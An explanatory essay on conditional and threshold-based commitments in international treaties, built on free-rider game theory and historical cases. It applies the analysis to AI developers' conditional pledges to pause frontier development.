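# Agreements that take effect only when enough others join: conditional and staged commitments, free-riding, and AI governance

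## What a conditional commitment is and why free-riding invites one

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds only if specified others also act or promise to act. States have long written such promises into treaties, under which a government signs and ratifies but owes nothing until enough other governments have done the same. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, contains a similar promise. Anthropic wrote that if developers had systems for verifying one another's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

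Taken literally, that sentence commits Anthropic to very little, because "We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own conduct. The forecast also depends on verification systems that do not yet exist and on the behaviour of unnamed rivals. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open. Readers disagree about how much the sentence means. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reads it as a market leader's public statement that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative work if competitors verifiably do the same. The Tech Trenches newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

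Much of that disagreement is about whether the rivals would ever meet the condition. That depends on what each gains by refusing, which is also the reason for attaching a condition.

### Why each party holds back

Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. The ozone layer is a standard example. A country that gives up ozone-destroying chemicals bears the cost itself, while the whole world gets the protection. Countries can therefore free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without bearing the cost of their own. The economist Barrett states in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that all countries can gain by managing such resources together, but that once they do, each would gain still more by free-riding on the others.

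A game with ten identical countries shows the problem precisely. Each country decides whether to act, for instance by cutting a pollutant. A country that acts gives up 3.5, in arbitrary units, and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If *k* countries act, each of them ends up with *k* − 3.5, and each country that doesn't act ends up with *k*.

| Other countries that act | Payoff from acting | Payoff from refusing |
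|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

A country that acts alone pays 3.5 and gets back 1, so it loses 2.5. If all ten countries act, each pays 3.5 and receives 10, so it gains 6.5. If nine act and one refuses, the one that refuses does best, gaining 9.

In every row, a country gets 2.5 more by refusing than by acting, so refusing is the better choice whatever the others do. Because all ten can work this out, they all refuse and each gets 0, although each would prefer the 6.5 it would get if all ten acted. A country that refuses gains 2.5 but deprives the other nine of 1 each, a net loss to the group of 6.5.

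The same result holds whenever the cost of acting is higher than the benefit to the country that acts but lower than the combined benefit to all countries; here 3.5 lies between 1 and 10. If the cost were below 1, each country would act without a treaty, and if it were above 10, no country should act. Game theorists call the case in between an *N*-player prisoners' dilemma, after the two-person puzzle in which each prisoner does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

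Could the ten countries simply agree to act? The literature on environmental treaties judges such agreements by asking whether they are self-enforcing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the usual test, which has two parts: no member can improve its payoff by leaving, and no outsider can do better by joining. A bare promise by all ten fails it. If the other nine carry on regardless, a country that leaves moves from 6.5 to 9. A conditional commitment is an attempt to change that comparison, by making the action of the nine depend on the tenth, so that the country that leaves falls to 0 instead. (Whether the nine would really stand idle is another matter.)

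Using a linear version of the same dilemma, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three countries or 200 or more.

The ten-country game fits AI development only in part. Felstead cites earlier work by Amanda Askell and others that describes the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its interest to defect. This matches the game, but a country that refuses to join there only saves its costs. A developer that keeps training while the others pause could also take the lead, as Anthropic points out. Its reward for refusing would then be larger than in the game, and those who paused may end up worse off than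 if nobody had paused.

Laboratories may also refuse to pause for a reason unrelated to free-riding. Felstead notes that each may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it ought to keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but the laboratories would also have kept going if they had not wanted a pause on any terms. A conditional offer helps to tell these cases apart, because a developer that turns down a pause even when all its rivals would verifiably join can no longer say it refused because they would not.

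### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Individuals and firms can sign contracts that a nation's courts will enforce, as the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, observes in a discussion of the prisoners' dilemma. States have no such third party to enforce their agreements. An injured country can turn to the International Court of Justice, but the offender need not defend itself there and nobody can force it to bear a penalty. In Barrett's account, therefore, no state has to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty, and a state that has ratified one may still choose not to comply.

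AI companies can turn to courts to enforce agreements between them, but the courts may be of little help. The FAO notes that many countries outlaw cartel agreements between firms, and Felstead argues that American antitrust law might condemn a joint pause as such an agreement because it restricts output.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for how a state's promise becomes binding. An agreement among many states usually goes through four steps.

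1. *Adoption* settles the text. All the states that drew it up must consent, unless they meet at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting are enough (the same majority can choose another rule).
2. *Signature* follows. Where a treaty calls for ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state to carry the treaty out. It does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.
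3. *Ratification* is the state's formal consent to be bound, usually after its parliament or another domestic body has approved. The state commonly deposits a document to this effect with a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official record.
4. *Entry into force* is the moment at which the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it.

Months or years can pass between ratification and entry into force, and the convention uses separate terms for a state's position before and after. A "contracting State" has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is in force. A "party" has consented, and the treaty is in force for it. A state that has ratified a treaty still waiting for others to join is a contracting State but not yet a party. It must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms.

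Article 24 governs how that wait ends. A treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or the negotiating states agree. Without such a provision or agreement, it enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. A state that consents after the treaty is in force is normally bound from the date of its consent. Clauses on entry into force apply from the moment the text is adopted, since they have to operate before the rest of the treaty does.

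The default rule is therefore unanimity. If a treaty doesn't say what brings it into force, every negotiating state is a pivotal party, meaning that its refusal alone keeps the treaty from taking effect. This is hardly noticeable in an agreement between two countries, which typically takes effect when the second state signs (Diallo, 2014, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, an undergraduate paper). Among fifty or a hundred countries, the same rule would give each of them a veto.

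Most large treaties avoid this with a participation threshold, the number, share or list of parties that must join before the commitment takes effect. Writers on environmental treaties also call it a minimum participation clause. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of the assessment reports of the IPCC, the UN climate panel, defines it as a rule that binds no ratifying party until ratifications reach a set number. It adds that some agreements also require certain named countries, or countries of a certain kind, to be among them. Any threshold short of every negotiating state is less demanding than the default in Article 24, though people often think of a threshold as an extra hurdle.

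Even so, the wait can be long. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. It entered into force under its own Article 84 on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later.

### Four ways to make a commitment depend on others

A *threshold treaty* sets a single condition in a shared text, the same for every state. Until the number of ratifications reaches the threshold, joining brings a state neither burdens nor benefits, as the IPCC explains. The ratification that reaches the threshold obliges every state that has joined to begin at once. The condition is also easy to check, at least in principle, since the depositary only has to count the documents it has received.

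In a *ratification made conditional on others*, a single state consents to a treaty only if certain other states do, such as its main trading rival. The treaty itself may have a low threshold or none. The simplest method is for the state to wait until its rival has deposited its ratification before depositing its own. Two governments that both do this will wait for each other indefinitely, even if both want the treaty. A threshold avoids this deadlock because states can deposit their ratifications one at a time, with none taking effect until the threshold is met.

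A state might instead write the condition into its consent. The United Nations convention has no article devoted to that. Article 20(2) comes closest. It covers treaties among a limited number of states in which applying the whole text between all parties is "an essential condition of the consent of each one". A state that wants to exempt itself from a provision of such a treaty needs all the parties to accept the exemption. The drafters recognised that one state's consent can depend on what the others have accepted, but the article deals with exemptions and does not cover the case where another state never joins.

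A *unilateral "if you do, I will" pledge* needs no shared text. The party making it writes the condition and, unless it says otherwise, decides whether others have met it. Anthropic's June sentence is a weak pledge of this kind. The ten-country game shows why such pledges are easy to make but hard to rely on. A country that announces "I will act if the other nine do" risks nothing as long as one of them refuses. If all nine do act, the country gets 6.5 by keeping its word and 9 by breaking it, so it is tempted to break the pledge as soon as the condition is met. The other nine have some protection only if they can see the breach and stop acting in response.

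A *staged commitment* is a promise whose obligations grow in steps, by date or as others join. It differs from the other forms in that some duty, usually a light one, can apply from the start. Suppose a country in the game could take one fifth of the action, with one fifth of the cost and benefit. Acting alone, it would bear a cost of 0.7 and gain 0.2, so it would lose 0.5 instead of the 2.5 it would lose by taking the full action. The smaller loss makes it easier to go first, and the others can observe the result before deciding on their next step. If every later step requires others to join first, the free-rider problem returns at each one.

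These forms can overlap, and a treaty with a threshold may well have stages after it enters into force. All of them make a party's duty depend, wholly or in part, on what other parties do or on an agreed calendar. A pledge can instead be triggered by a sign of danger, as one of Anthropic's was until February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the company would stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. This condition did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic considered rivals when it decided to drop the pledge. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

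A trigger based on a danger sign is meant to show whether restraint is needed, and a developer that acts on it does not have to wait for a reluctant competitor. But it does not protect against free-riders, and a developer that stops alone is in the position of the country that ends up with −2.5. A trigger based on what other parties do protects against free-riders but does not show whether there is any danger. Some proposals use both. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead summarises, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models until the problem has been dealt with.

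Anthropic's more recent statements lean towards making its commitments depend on the danger sign. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company said on the same day that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. It will extend the delay if its own progress on security is unsatisfactory by then, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). These terms do not depend on what OpenAI, Google or anyone else does. Amodei is asking for a law to cover the rest of the industry, which would supply the outside enforcer that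 the ten countries in the game do not have.

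## Deciding how many parties must agree

A party that makes a conditional promise has to say how many others must join before it acts. If it requires too few, the group that forms may lose by acting, but if it requires everyone, any single party can stop the rest from acting. The lower limit is easy to calculate in the ten-country game.

### The smallest group that gains by acting

If three of the ten countries act and seven refuse, each of the three gets −0.5, which is worse than if nobody had acted. If four act, each gets 0.5, so four is the smallest group that gains even when everyone else abstains. Schelling (1973) called this number *k* in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a study of either-or choices such as whether to join a treaty. Any agreement that takes effect with fewer than *k* members leaves them worse off than no agreement.

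In a group of four, each member gets 0.5, while each of the six countries outside gets 4 for doing nothing. Schelling describes such members as "resentful of the free riders" but still better off. The fact that outsiders would do better doesn't mean that a government would lose by joining.

The size of *k* depends on costs and benefits. If acting cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, nine countries acting together would each lose 0.5, and countries would gain only if all ten acted. It would then be reasonable to require everyone to join.

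Schelling adds that *k* can change as the number of outsiders grows. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, however many other ships sail past. But if they want to ration their catch, the number of outsiders matters more than the number of members, because every unrestrained vessel can take the whales that members leave. If there are enough such vessels, no number of whalers gains by holding back. Drivers who leave their cars at home to relieve a crowded turnpike face the same problem if other drivers fill the space.

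### Reasons to add more parties

The simplest reason to go beyond *k* is that each new party adds to the total benefit. In the ten-country game, every extra country that acts leaves the group 6.5 better off. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, similarly argues for inclusive treaties on the grounds that a group that leaves a state out forgoes whatever that state would have contributed. This holds only while the benefit of an extra member's effort exceeds the burden of making it. Schelling sketches a road-rationing scheme in which a little over half the drivers supply most of the relief. The total benefit peaks when about three quarters take part, so recruiting the last quarter would make drivers as a whole worse off.

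Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or firms outside the agreement, is a separate reason. In the whaling case, outsiders may do more because the members do less, whereas those in the ten-country game carry on as before. Leakage is most serious when outsiders can expand cheaply and sell to the same customers. It also makes the number of members a misleading measure, because adding ten small countries achieves little if one large outsider can replace everything the members give up.

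Domestic industries more often complain of competitive disadvantage. Ice-hockey players whom *Newsweek* interviewed in 1969, and whom Schelling quotes, gave this as one of their reasons for not wearing helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them less effective than bareheaded opponents. The complaint is about who bears the loss, and it can be valid even if the agreement reduces the overall problem. But it applies only to rivals in the same market. A steel mill may compete with mills on another continent, whereas a power station usually does not compete with stations that far away. A government with this worry therefore needs its main competitors to join, but can do without most other countries.

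Even if it would lose no sales, a party may object that it is unfair to carry a burden that others in the same position refuse. This objection is strong when the parties have similar wealth and similar responsibility for the problem. Between rich and poor countries, fairness can instead justify unequal terms, because equal terms would be a heavier burden on the countries least able to afford them.

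Legitimacy matters most when members intend to impose something on outsiders. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that Abram and Antonia Chayes, two scholars of treaty compliance, doubted the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions because only major powers can impose them. The same doubt applies when a few powerful states write rules for everyone. A group that restrains only its own members has less need for wide approval.

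### Goods that one outsider can destroy

All these reasons allow for an agreement that does some good with some countries missing, but for certain goods that is impossible. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. He described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount any party provides, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. If three parties contribute 2, 5 and 8 units, everyone gets 15 units under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 8 under the best-shot rule.

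| Rule | Amount available to all | Example | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 | Cutting a pollutant that mixes in the air | Enough parties to make the effort worthwhile |
| Weakest link | min(2, 5, 8) = 2 | A dike around an island, each owner building one stretch | Everyone |
| Best shot | max(2, 5, 8) = 8 | Discovering a cure that anyone may copy | One capable party |

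Hirshleifer observes that under the weakest-link rule each individual has a veto on the total. The rule discourages free-riding because an owner who skimps on his stretch of dike floods his own land along with everyone else's, so he can't rely on his neighbours' work in place of his own. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed the predictions.

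Smallpox is the best-known weakest-link case among states. A country that had eliminated the disease still had to vaccinate as long as the virus circulated anywhere, since one traveller could bring it back. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In 1980 the organisation's member states declared the disease eradicated, and routine vaccination could end.

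The ten-country game needs only new payoffs to fit this case. Suppose each country can pay 2 to eliminate the disease at home. If all ten do so, each saves 5 by ending vaccination. If even one fails, nobody saves anything. (The example leaves out what a country gains from the health of its own people, which gives it a further reason to act.)

| Other countries that eliminate the disease | Payoff from eliminating | Payoff from refusing |
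|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 |

Here the tenth country loses 3 by refusing after the other nine have acted, whereas in the pollution game it gained 2.5. It has no reason to break its word, and its only worry is whether the others will do their part. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A conditional promise suits it well because the tenth country wants to keep a promise that says "I will if all of you will." Its threat to hold back is also credible, because a country that acted without the others would waste its 2. By contrast, the IPCC notes that for most environmental agreements, a threat to do nothing unless enough others join is not credible.

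Assurance can still fail. If every country expects the others to do nothing, each does best by doing nothing too, and all ten stay at 0. Small doubts about each country also compound. If each of the other nine independently has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, all nine succeed 63 per cent of the time, and a country that pays its 2 can expect to come out 1.15 ahead. If each has a 90 per cent chance, all nine succeed only 39 per cent of the time, and the same country can expect a slight loss. It would do better to keep vaccinating, even though every government wants eradication and will probably do its part.

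The real campaign met a version of this problem, because some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox and depended on help from others. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that in theory neither eradication nor the help should have been open to free-riding. Yet the money was hard to raise, even though the global benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* puts the trouble down to free-riding among the rich countries asked to pay. That is plausible, since one donor's dollar replaces another's and contributions simply add up. A weakest-link good can therefore need every country's participation and still depend on a fund that suffers from the ordinary free-rider problem. (Whether restraint in AI development is a weakest-link good depends on how much harm a single reckless developer could do.)

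### What each extra party costs

When a good can be provided without everyone, requiring everyone to join makes the agreement less likely to take effect, because each required party has a veto. If ten governments must all ratify a treaty, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so within five years, the treaty has a 60 per cent chance of being in force by then. With fifty governments, the chance is about 8 per cent. The problem the treaty addresses may grow while governments that have ratified wait for the rest. A government that knows the others are waiting for it can also become a holdout, withholding consent to block the agreement or to get something in return.

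Negotiators can win over reluctant states by asking less of every state. Negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to combat pollution in that sea, reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement. Downs and colleagues call the result "an embarrassing failure" because pollution increased.

An article by Downs and colleagues began a long dispute over whether agreements must give up depth to gain breadth. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. States usually comply with their treaties, even without enforcement, and this had reassured many scholars. Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply because they choose easy treaties, much as a school orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by playing simpler pieces.

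They supported this with a model of two countries whose tariffs would be 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each side punishes a violation by raising its own tariffs for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even if the punishment lasts for ever, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

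Downs and colleagues suggested a possible strategy based on this, which is to admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules and let them set and enforce a higher standard. It might explain why agreements with many members tend to be shallow. But they answered "We do not know" when they asked whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community.

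Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group can soften the choice by starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others over time. They examined the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements with this argument in mind. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, that vote by simple majority on a single policy for all members. If all eleven vote, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the first five form the group, the third state's preference wins, and the policy is stricter.

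Gilligan objects that this result depends on every member having the same policy. Some agreements do need a single policy, such as the European Union's common currency, but the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set different limits for different countries. In his model, one state proposes a separate limit for each state it invites, and if any of them refuses, bargaining goes to another round. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit 2.

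| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three similar states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| High-emitting state | 2 | 2 (outside) | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The high emitter gets an easy limit, but its reduction is worth so much to the three similar states that the proposer can ask them to cut further too. Adding the least willing state therefore makes the treaty deeper. But the high emitter would prefer to stay out while the other four cut. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts, though he admits that real treaties seldom require this. His case for breadth therefore depends on a unanimity requirement, which gives every invited state a veto.

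Evidence from actual treaties supports parts of both positions. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) counts how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. It also codes whether each text contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help, and controls for the agreement's age and subject.

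| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Definite targets do seem to discourage states from joining. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement don't seem to, although Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most such provisions are "little more than nominal". The figure for developing countries is too large to attribute to money alone, since negotiators probably include aid in treaties they already expect poor countries to join. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, finds little support for the trade-off in the few such comparisons that exist.

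Downs and colleagues would recognise a limitation of these comparisons, which cover only treaties that negotiators finished and leave out proposals so demanding that the talks collapsed. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a text. Negotiators can learn more from their findings about which terms attract ratifications than about how demanding a treaty for everyone could have been. Still, the findings give some reason to think that a large group need not settle for weak terms if members can take on different obligations and the poorer ones get help. A large group is much harder to assemble if every member must meet the same numerical target.

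### "Others must join first" as a reason and as an excuse

An agreement can look unfair to members that must do more than others, and legislators who object for that reason may ask for wider membership. Legislators who want no agreement at all may ask for the same thing. Two debates, held two centuries apart, show how hard it is to tell which motive a legislator has.

Britain was among the largest carriers of enslaved Africans while Parliament debated abolishing the British trade, from the late 1780s until 1807. Defenders of the trade argued that French, Dutch and other foreign ships would take over whatever the British gave up (leakage), so abolition would ruin merchants and planters (competitive disadvantage) without sparing any Africans. William Pitt, the prime minister, answered in 1792 that the trade would never end if every nation waited for all the others. He added that other nations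 could use Britain's own trade as an excuse to continue theirs.

By the time Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, the Royal Navy had weakened the rivals whom the trade's defenders feared most by driving much French and Dutch shipping from the Atlantic during the war. The United States banned the import of slaves from the start of 1808. Even so, the prediction was partly right. Roughly a quarter of all the Africans whom slavers carried across the Atlantic were taken after 1807, mostly to Brazil and Cuba on Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships. How much of this was leakage is uncertain, because demand for sugar and coffee was rising and planters in Brazil and Cuba would probably have bought more people even if British ships had stayed in the trade.

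Abolition also changed what Britain wanted from other countries, because Caribbean planters who could no longer buy slaves had a reason to want the same rule for their competitors. British governments paid Spain and Portugal to restrict the trade, negotiated treaties that let the navy search foreign ships, and in 1850 sent warships into Brazilian harbours. Brazil suppressed the trade soon afterwards, and the traffic to Cuba ended in the 1860s. The other countries followed slowly, and Britain's example alone was not enough. But if Parliament had waited for Spain and Portugal, it would probably have waited for decades and had little standing to press them.

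The second debate was about the climate. In July 1997, less than five months before the conference that produced the Kyoto Protocol, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators advised against signing any agreement that set new emission limits for industrial countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. In a separate clause, they opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. They cited the rapid growth of developing countries' emissions, American job losses and trade disadvantages, and the unequal treatment of industrial and developing countries.

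Some of the Senate's reasoning was sound. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter about a decade later, so a treaty that never limited China could not have adequately limited global emissions. But in Berlin in 1995, governments including the United States had agreed that the coming round would place no new commitments on developing countries, so negotiators could not meet the Senate's condition without reopening that agreement. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption of countries such as China and India as well as the harm to the American economy. The protocol entered into force without the United States.

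The obvious way to tell a real concern from a polite refusal is to ask what the objector would do if the others did join. One hockey player in Schelling's article said that if the league made everyone wear helmets, "nobody would mind". People don't always do what they say they will, though. Another player announced after a teammate's head injury that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

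Conduct is better evidence of whether a party's concern is real. If it is, the party has reason to say who must join and what they must do, to ask for something the others could conceivably accept, and to put some effort into getting it. In 1787 Pitt, who favoured abolition, had a diplomat sound out the French about ending the slave trade together. The trade's defenders also argued that it trained sailors and added to national wealth. A French ban would not have answered those arguments, and they would hardly have given up the trade because France had.

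The Byrd-Hagel resolution is a mixed case. It specified which countries had to act and when, without requiring them to match US cuts. But its clause on economic harm gave senators a reason to refuse a treaty even if China and India had accepted limits. Senators with opposite aims also voted for the resolution. John Kerry wanted a climate treaty, while Chuck Hagel opposed the one that emerged from Kyoto. A vote on a treaty that bound developing countries would have separated the two groups, but no president submitted one to that Senate.

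## Setting the participation threshold: theory and experiments

A government that sincerely wants others to join first can ask for a participation threshold in the treaty. In the ten-country game, where a country that acts gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, negotiators can set the threshold at any number up to ten. A high threshold can bring more benefit and leave fewer free-riders, but only if the countries that have ratified would really not act when too few others join them.

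### The game with and without a threshold

Suppose there is no threshold, and countries may form a group that acts only if its members gain, which requires at least four members. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting, and the leaving country's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins the four, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. The group of four is self-enforcing because no country gains by leaving or joining. A group of five is not, because any member can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 4 by leaving while the other four continue to act.

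Suppose the treaty takes effect only when seven countries have ratified it. Once six have done so, the next country gets 3.5 by ratifying and 0 if the treaty fails, so it ratifies. An eighth country would get 4.5 by ratifying and 7 by not ratifying, so it stays out. With a threshold of ten, the treaty needs every country, so each gets 6.5 if all ratify and 0 if it refuses.

| Threshold | Countries that act | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
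|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | (nobody outside) | 65 |

A threshold of seven doesn't determine which seven of the ten countries will act, and each would rather be one of the three outside. It also doesn't guarantee that any will act. If fewer than six countries are going to ratify, another country's ratification won't bring the agreement into force, so all ten may stay out. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, analyse a game with payoffs of the same form and note that a group can fail to form even when its members would have profited from it.

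Unanimity has an advantage here because ratifying never leaves a country worse off than refusing. Under a threshold of ten, a country that ratifies gets 6.5 if all the others do too and 0 if they don't, while a country that refuses gets 0 either way. Under a threshold of seven, however, a country that turns out to be the eighth to ratify is 2.5 worse off than if it had stayed out.

### Would the other nine really do nothing?

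All this assumes that a refusal leaves every country with 0. Suppose nine countries ratify and the tenth refuses. The treaty does not take effect, but the nine would each get 5.5 by going ahead anyway, and they can easily write a new treaty with a threshold of nine. If the tenth country expects them to do that, it expects 9 from refusing and only 6.5 from ratifying, so it refuses. Every country can reason the same way, so several end up waiting for the rest to go ahead, even though the rule was meant to make each country indispensable.

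But the refuser may be too confident. Once nine countries set out to act without the tenth, one of them may refuse too, and then another. If the group shrinks to four, the original refuser gets 4 at most and would have done better to ratify. Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, uses a similar argument to defend a quota of 100 per cent. She argues that groups that hold together without a quota tend to be so small that, if the treaty fails, there is almost no cooperation.

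In the ten-country game her defence only partly works. A group of eight would also hold together if its members looked far enough ahead, because each gets 4.5, while a member that left would cause the group to shrink to four and end up with 4. A refuser that expects the others to stop at eight therefore expects 8, which is still more than 6.5. So the strength of the threat depends on how far the refuser thinks the group would shrink, which the treaty's text can't determine.

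The threat would be most believable if the nine could not usefully provide the good alone, as with eradicating a disease. The ten could also agree in advance to penalise any country that acts under a smaller treaty. But the penalty would have to exceed 5.5 for each country, and governments are unlikely to agree to fines for cutting pollution.

Delay also helps. Treat the payoffs as yearly and suppose that governments look twenty years ahead. Ratifying brings 6.5 a year, or 130 in all. Refusing brings 9 a year, but only once the other nine have a new treaty in force, so it stops paying if they need more than about five and a half years to get one. Some treaties have taken longer than that to enter into force. (Trade penalties work differently, since they reduce what a country gets by staying outside.)

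Finally, the nine might refuse to go ahead because they resent the tenth, even if refusing leaves them worse off. Economists usually leave this out of their models of treaties, but it matters a good deal in experiments.

### Small groups and chosen thresholds

In the standard models, countries first decide at the same time whether to join a single coalition, and then every country chooses how much to do. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993) and Barrett's 1994 article on self-enforcing agreements both use this approach. Their test for a self-enforcing agreement comes from the theory of cartels. In the simplest versions, the countries are identical, everyone knows all the payoffs, and members do what they have promised.

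As Kohnz summarises this literature, the coalitions that pass the test are generally small, however many countries there are. In the ten-country game, the size of the group depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, so it would still be four if there were a hundred countries. Each of those four would get 0.5, whereas each country would get 96.5 if all hundred acted together.

A higher cost makes the group bigger but leaves less to share. If acting costs 9.5, all ten countries join, because the group needs every one of them, and each gains only 0.5. Barrett reached the same discouraging conclusion in his article: an agreement can hold many countries together only when cooperation adds little to what they would do alone.

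Many real treaties have more members than this predicts. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the United Nations convention on climate change as examples. He lists six changes to the standard assumptions that might explain their size, including a minimum participation clause.

Countries must also agree on the threshold itself, and it isn't obvious why a government that wants to free-ride would vote for a rule that makes free-riding harder. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, add a first stage in which countries set the threshold. They find that a partial coalition forms, held together by a threshold that constrains it. Their model also explains why all countries often agree on such a rule even when some don't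 intend to sign the treaty.

The explanation is easy to see with a threshold of eight. Members get 4.5 and outsiders get 8. Without a threshold, no country could have got more than 4. So every country gains from the rule, whichever side of it it ends up on, and a future outsider has the most to gain. (Seven just misses this standard, since a member's 3.5 is less than the 4 it might have had as an outsider.)

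Whether a country prefers a threshold of eight or ten depends on how likely it thinks it is to end up inside the agreement. If each country thinks it is as likely as any other to be inside, its average payoff rises by 0.65 for each additional member, and all ten should vote for unanimity. McEvoy and colleagues derive this result for identical players who care only about their own payoffs. But a country that is fairly sure it will stay outside would prefer a threshold of seven, eight or nine, which would give it more than the 6.5 it gets when everyone acts. So if countries can guess who will stay outside, voting on the threshold also means arguing over who will bear the burden.

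Countries also differ in what they stand to gain. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) extends the analysis to unequal countries and to different rules for sharing the gains. To see why the sharing rule matters, suppose one of the ten gets only 0.2 from each country that acts, while the rest get 1 as before. If all ten act, it gets 2 but spends 3.5 on acting, so it will veto a threshold of ten. If the other nine act without it, it gets 1.8 and they get 5.5 each after costs. The nine could each pay it 0.4 to join, which would leave it with 2.1 and each of them with 6.1, so all ten would be better off. The best threshold is therefore nine if the rule forbids such payments, but it can be ten if the rule allows them.

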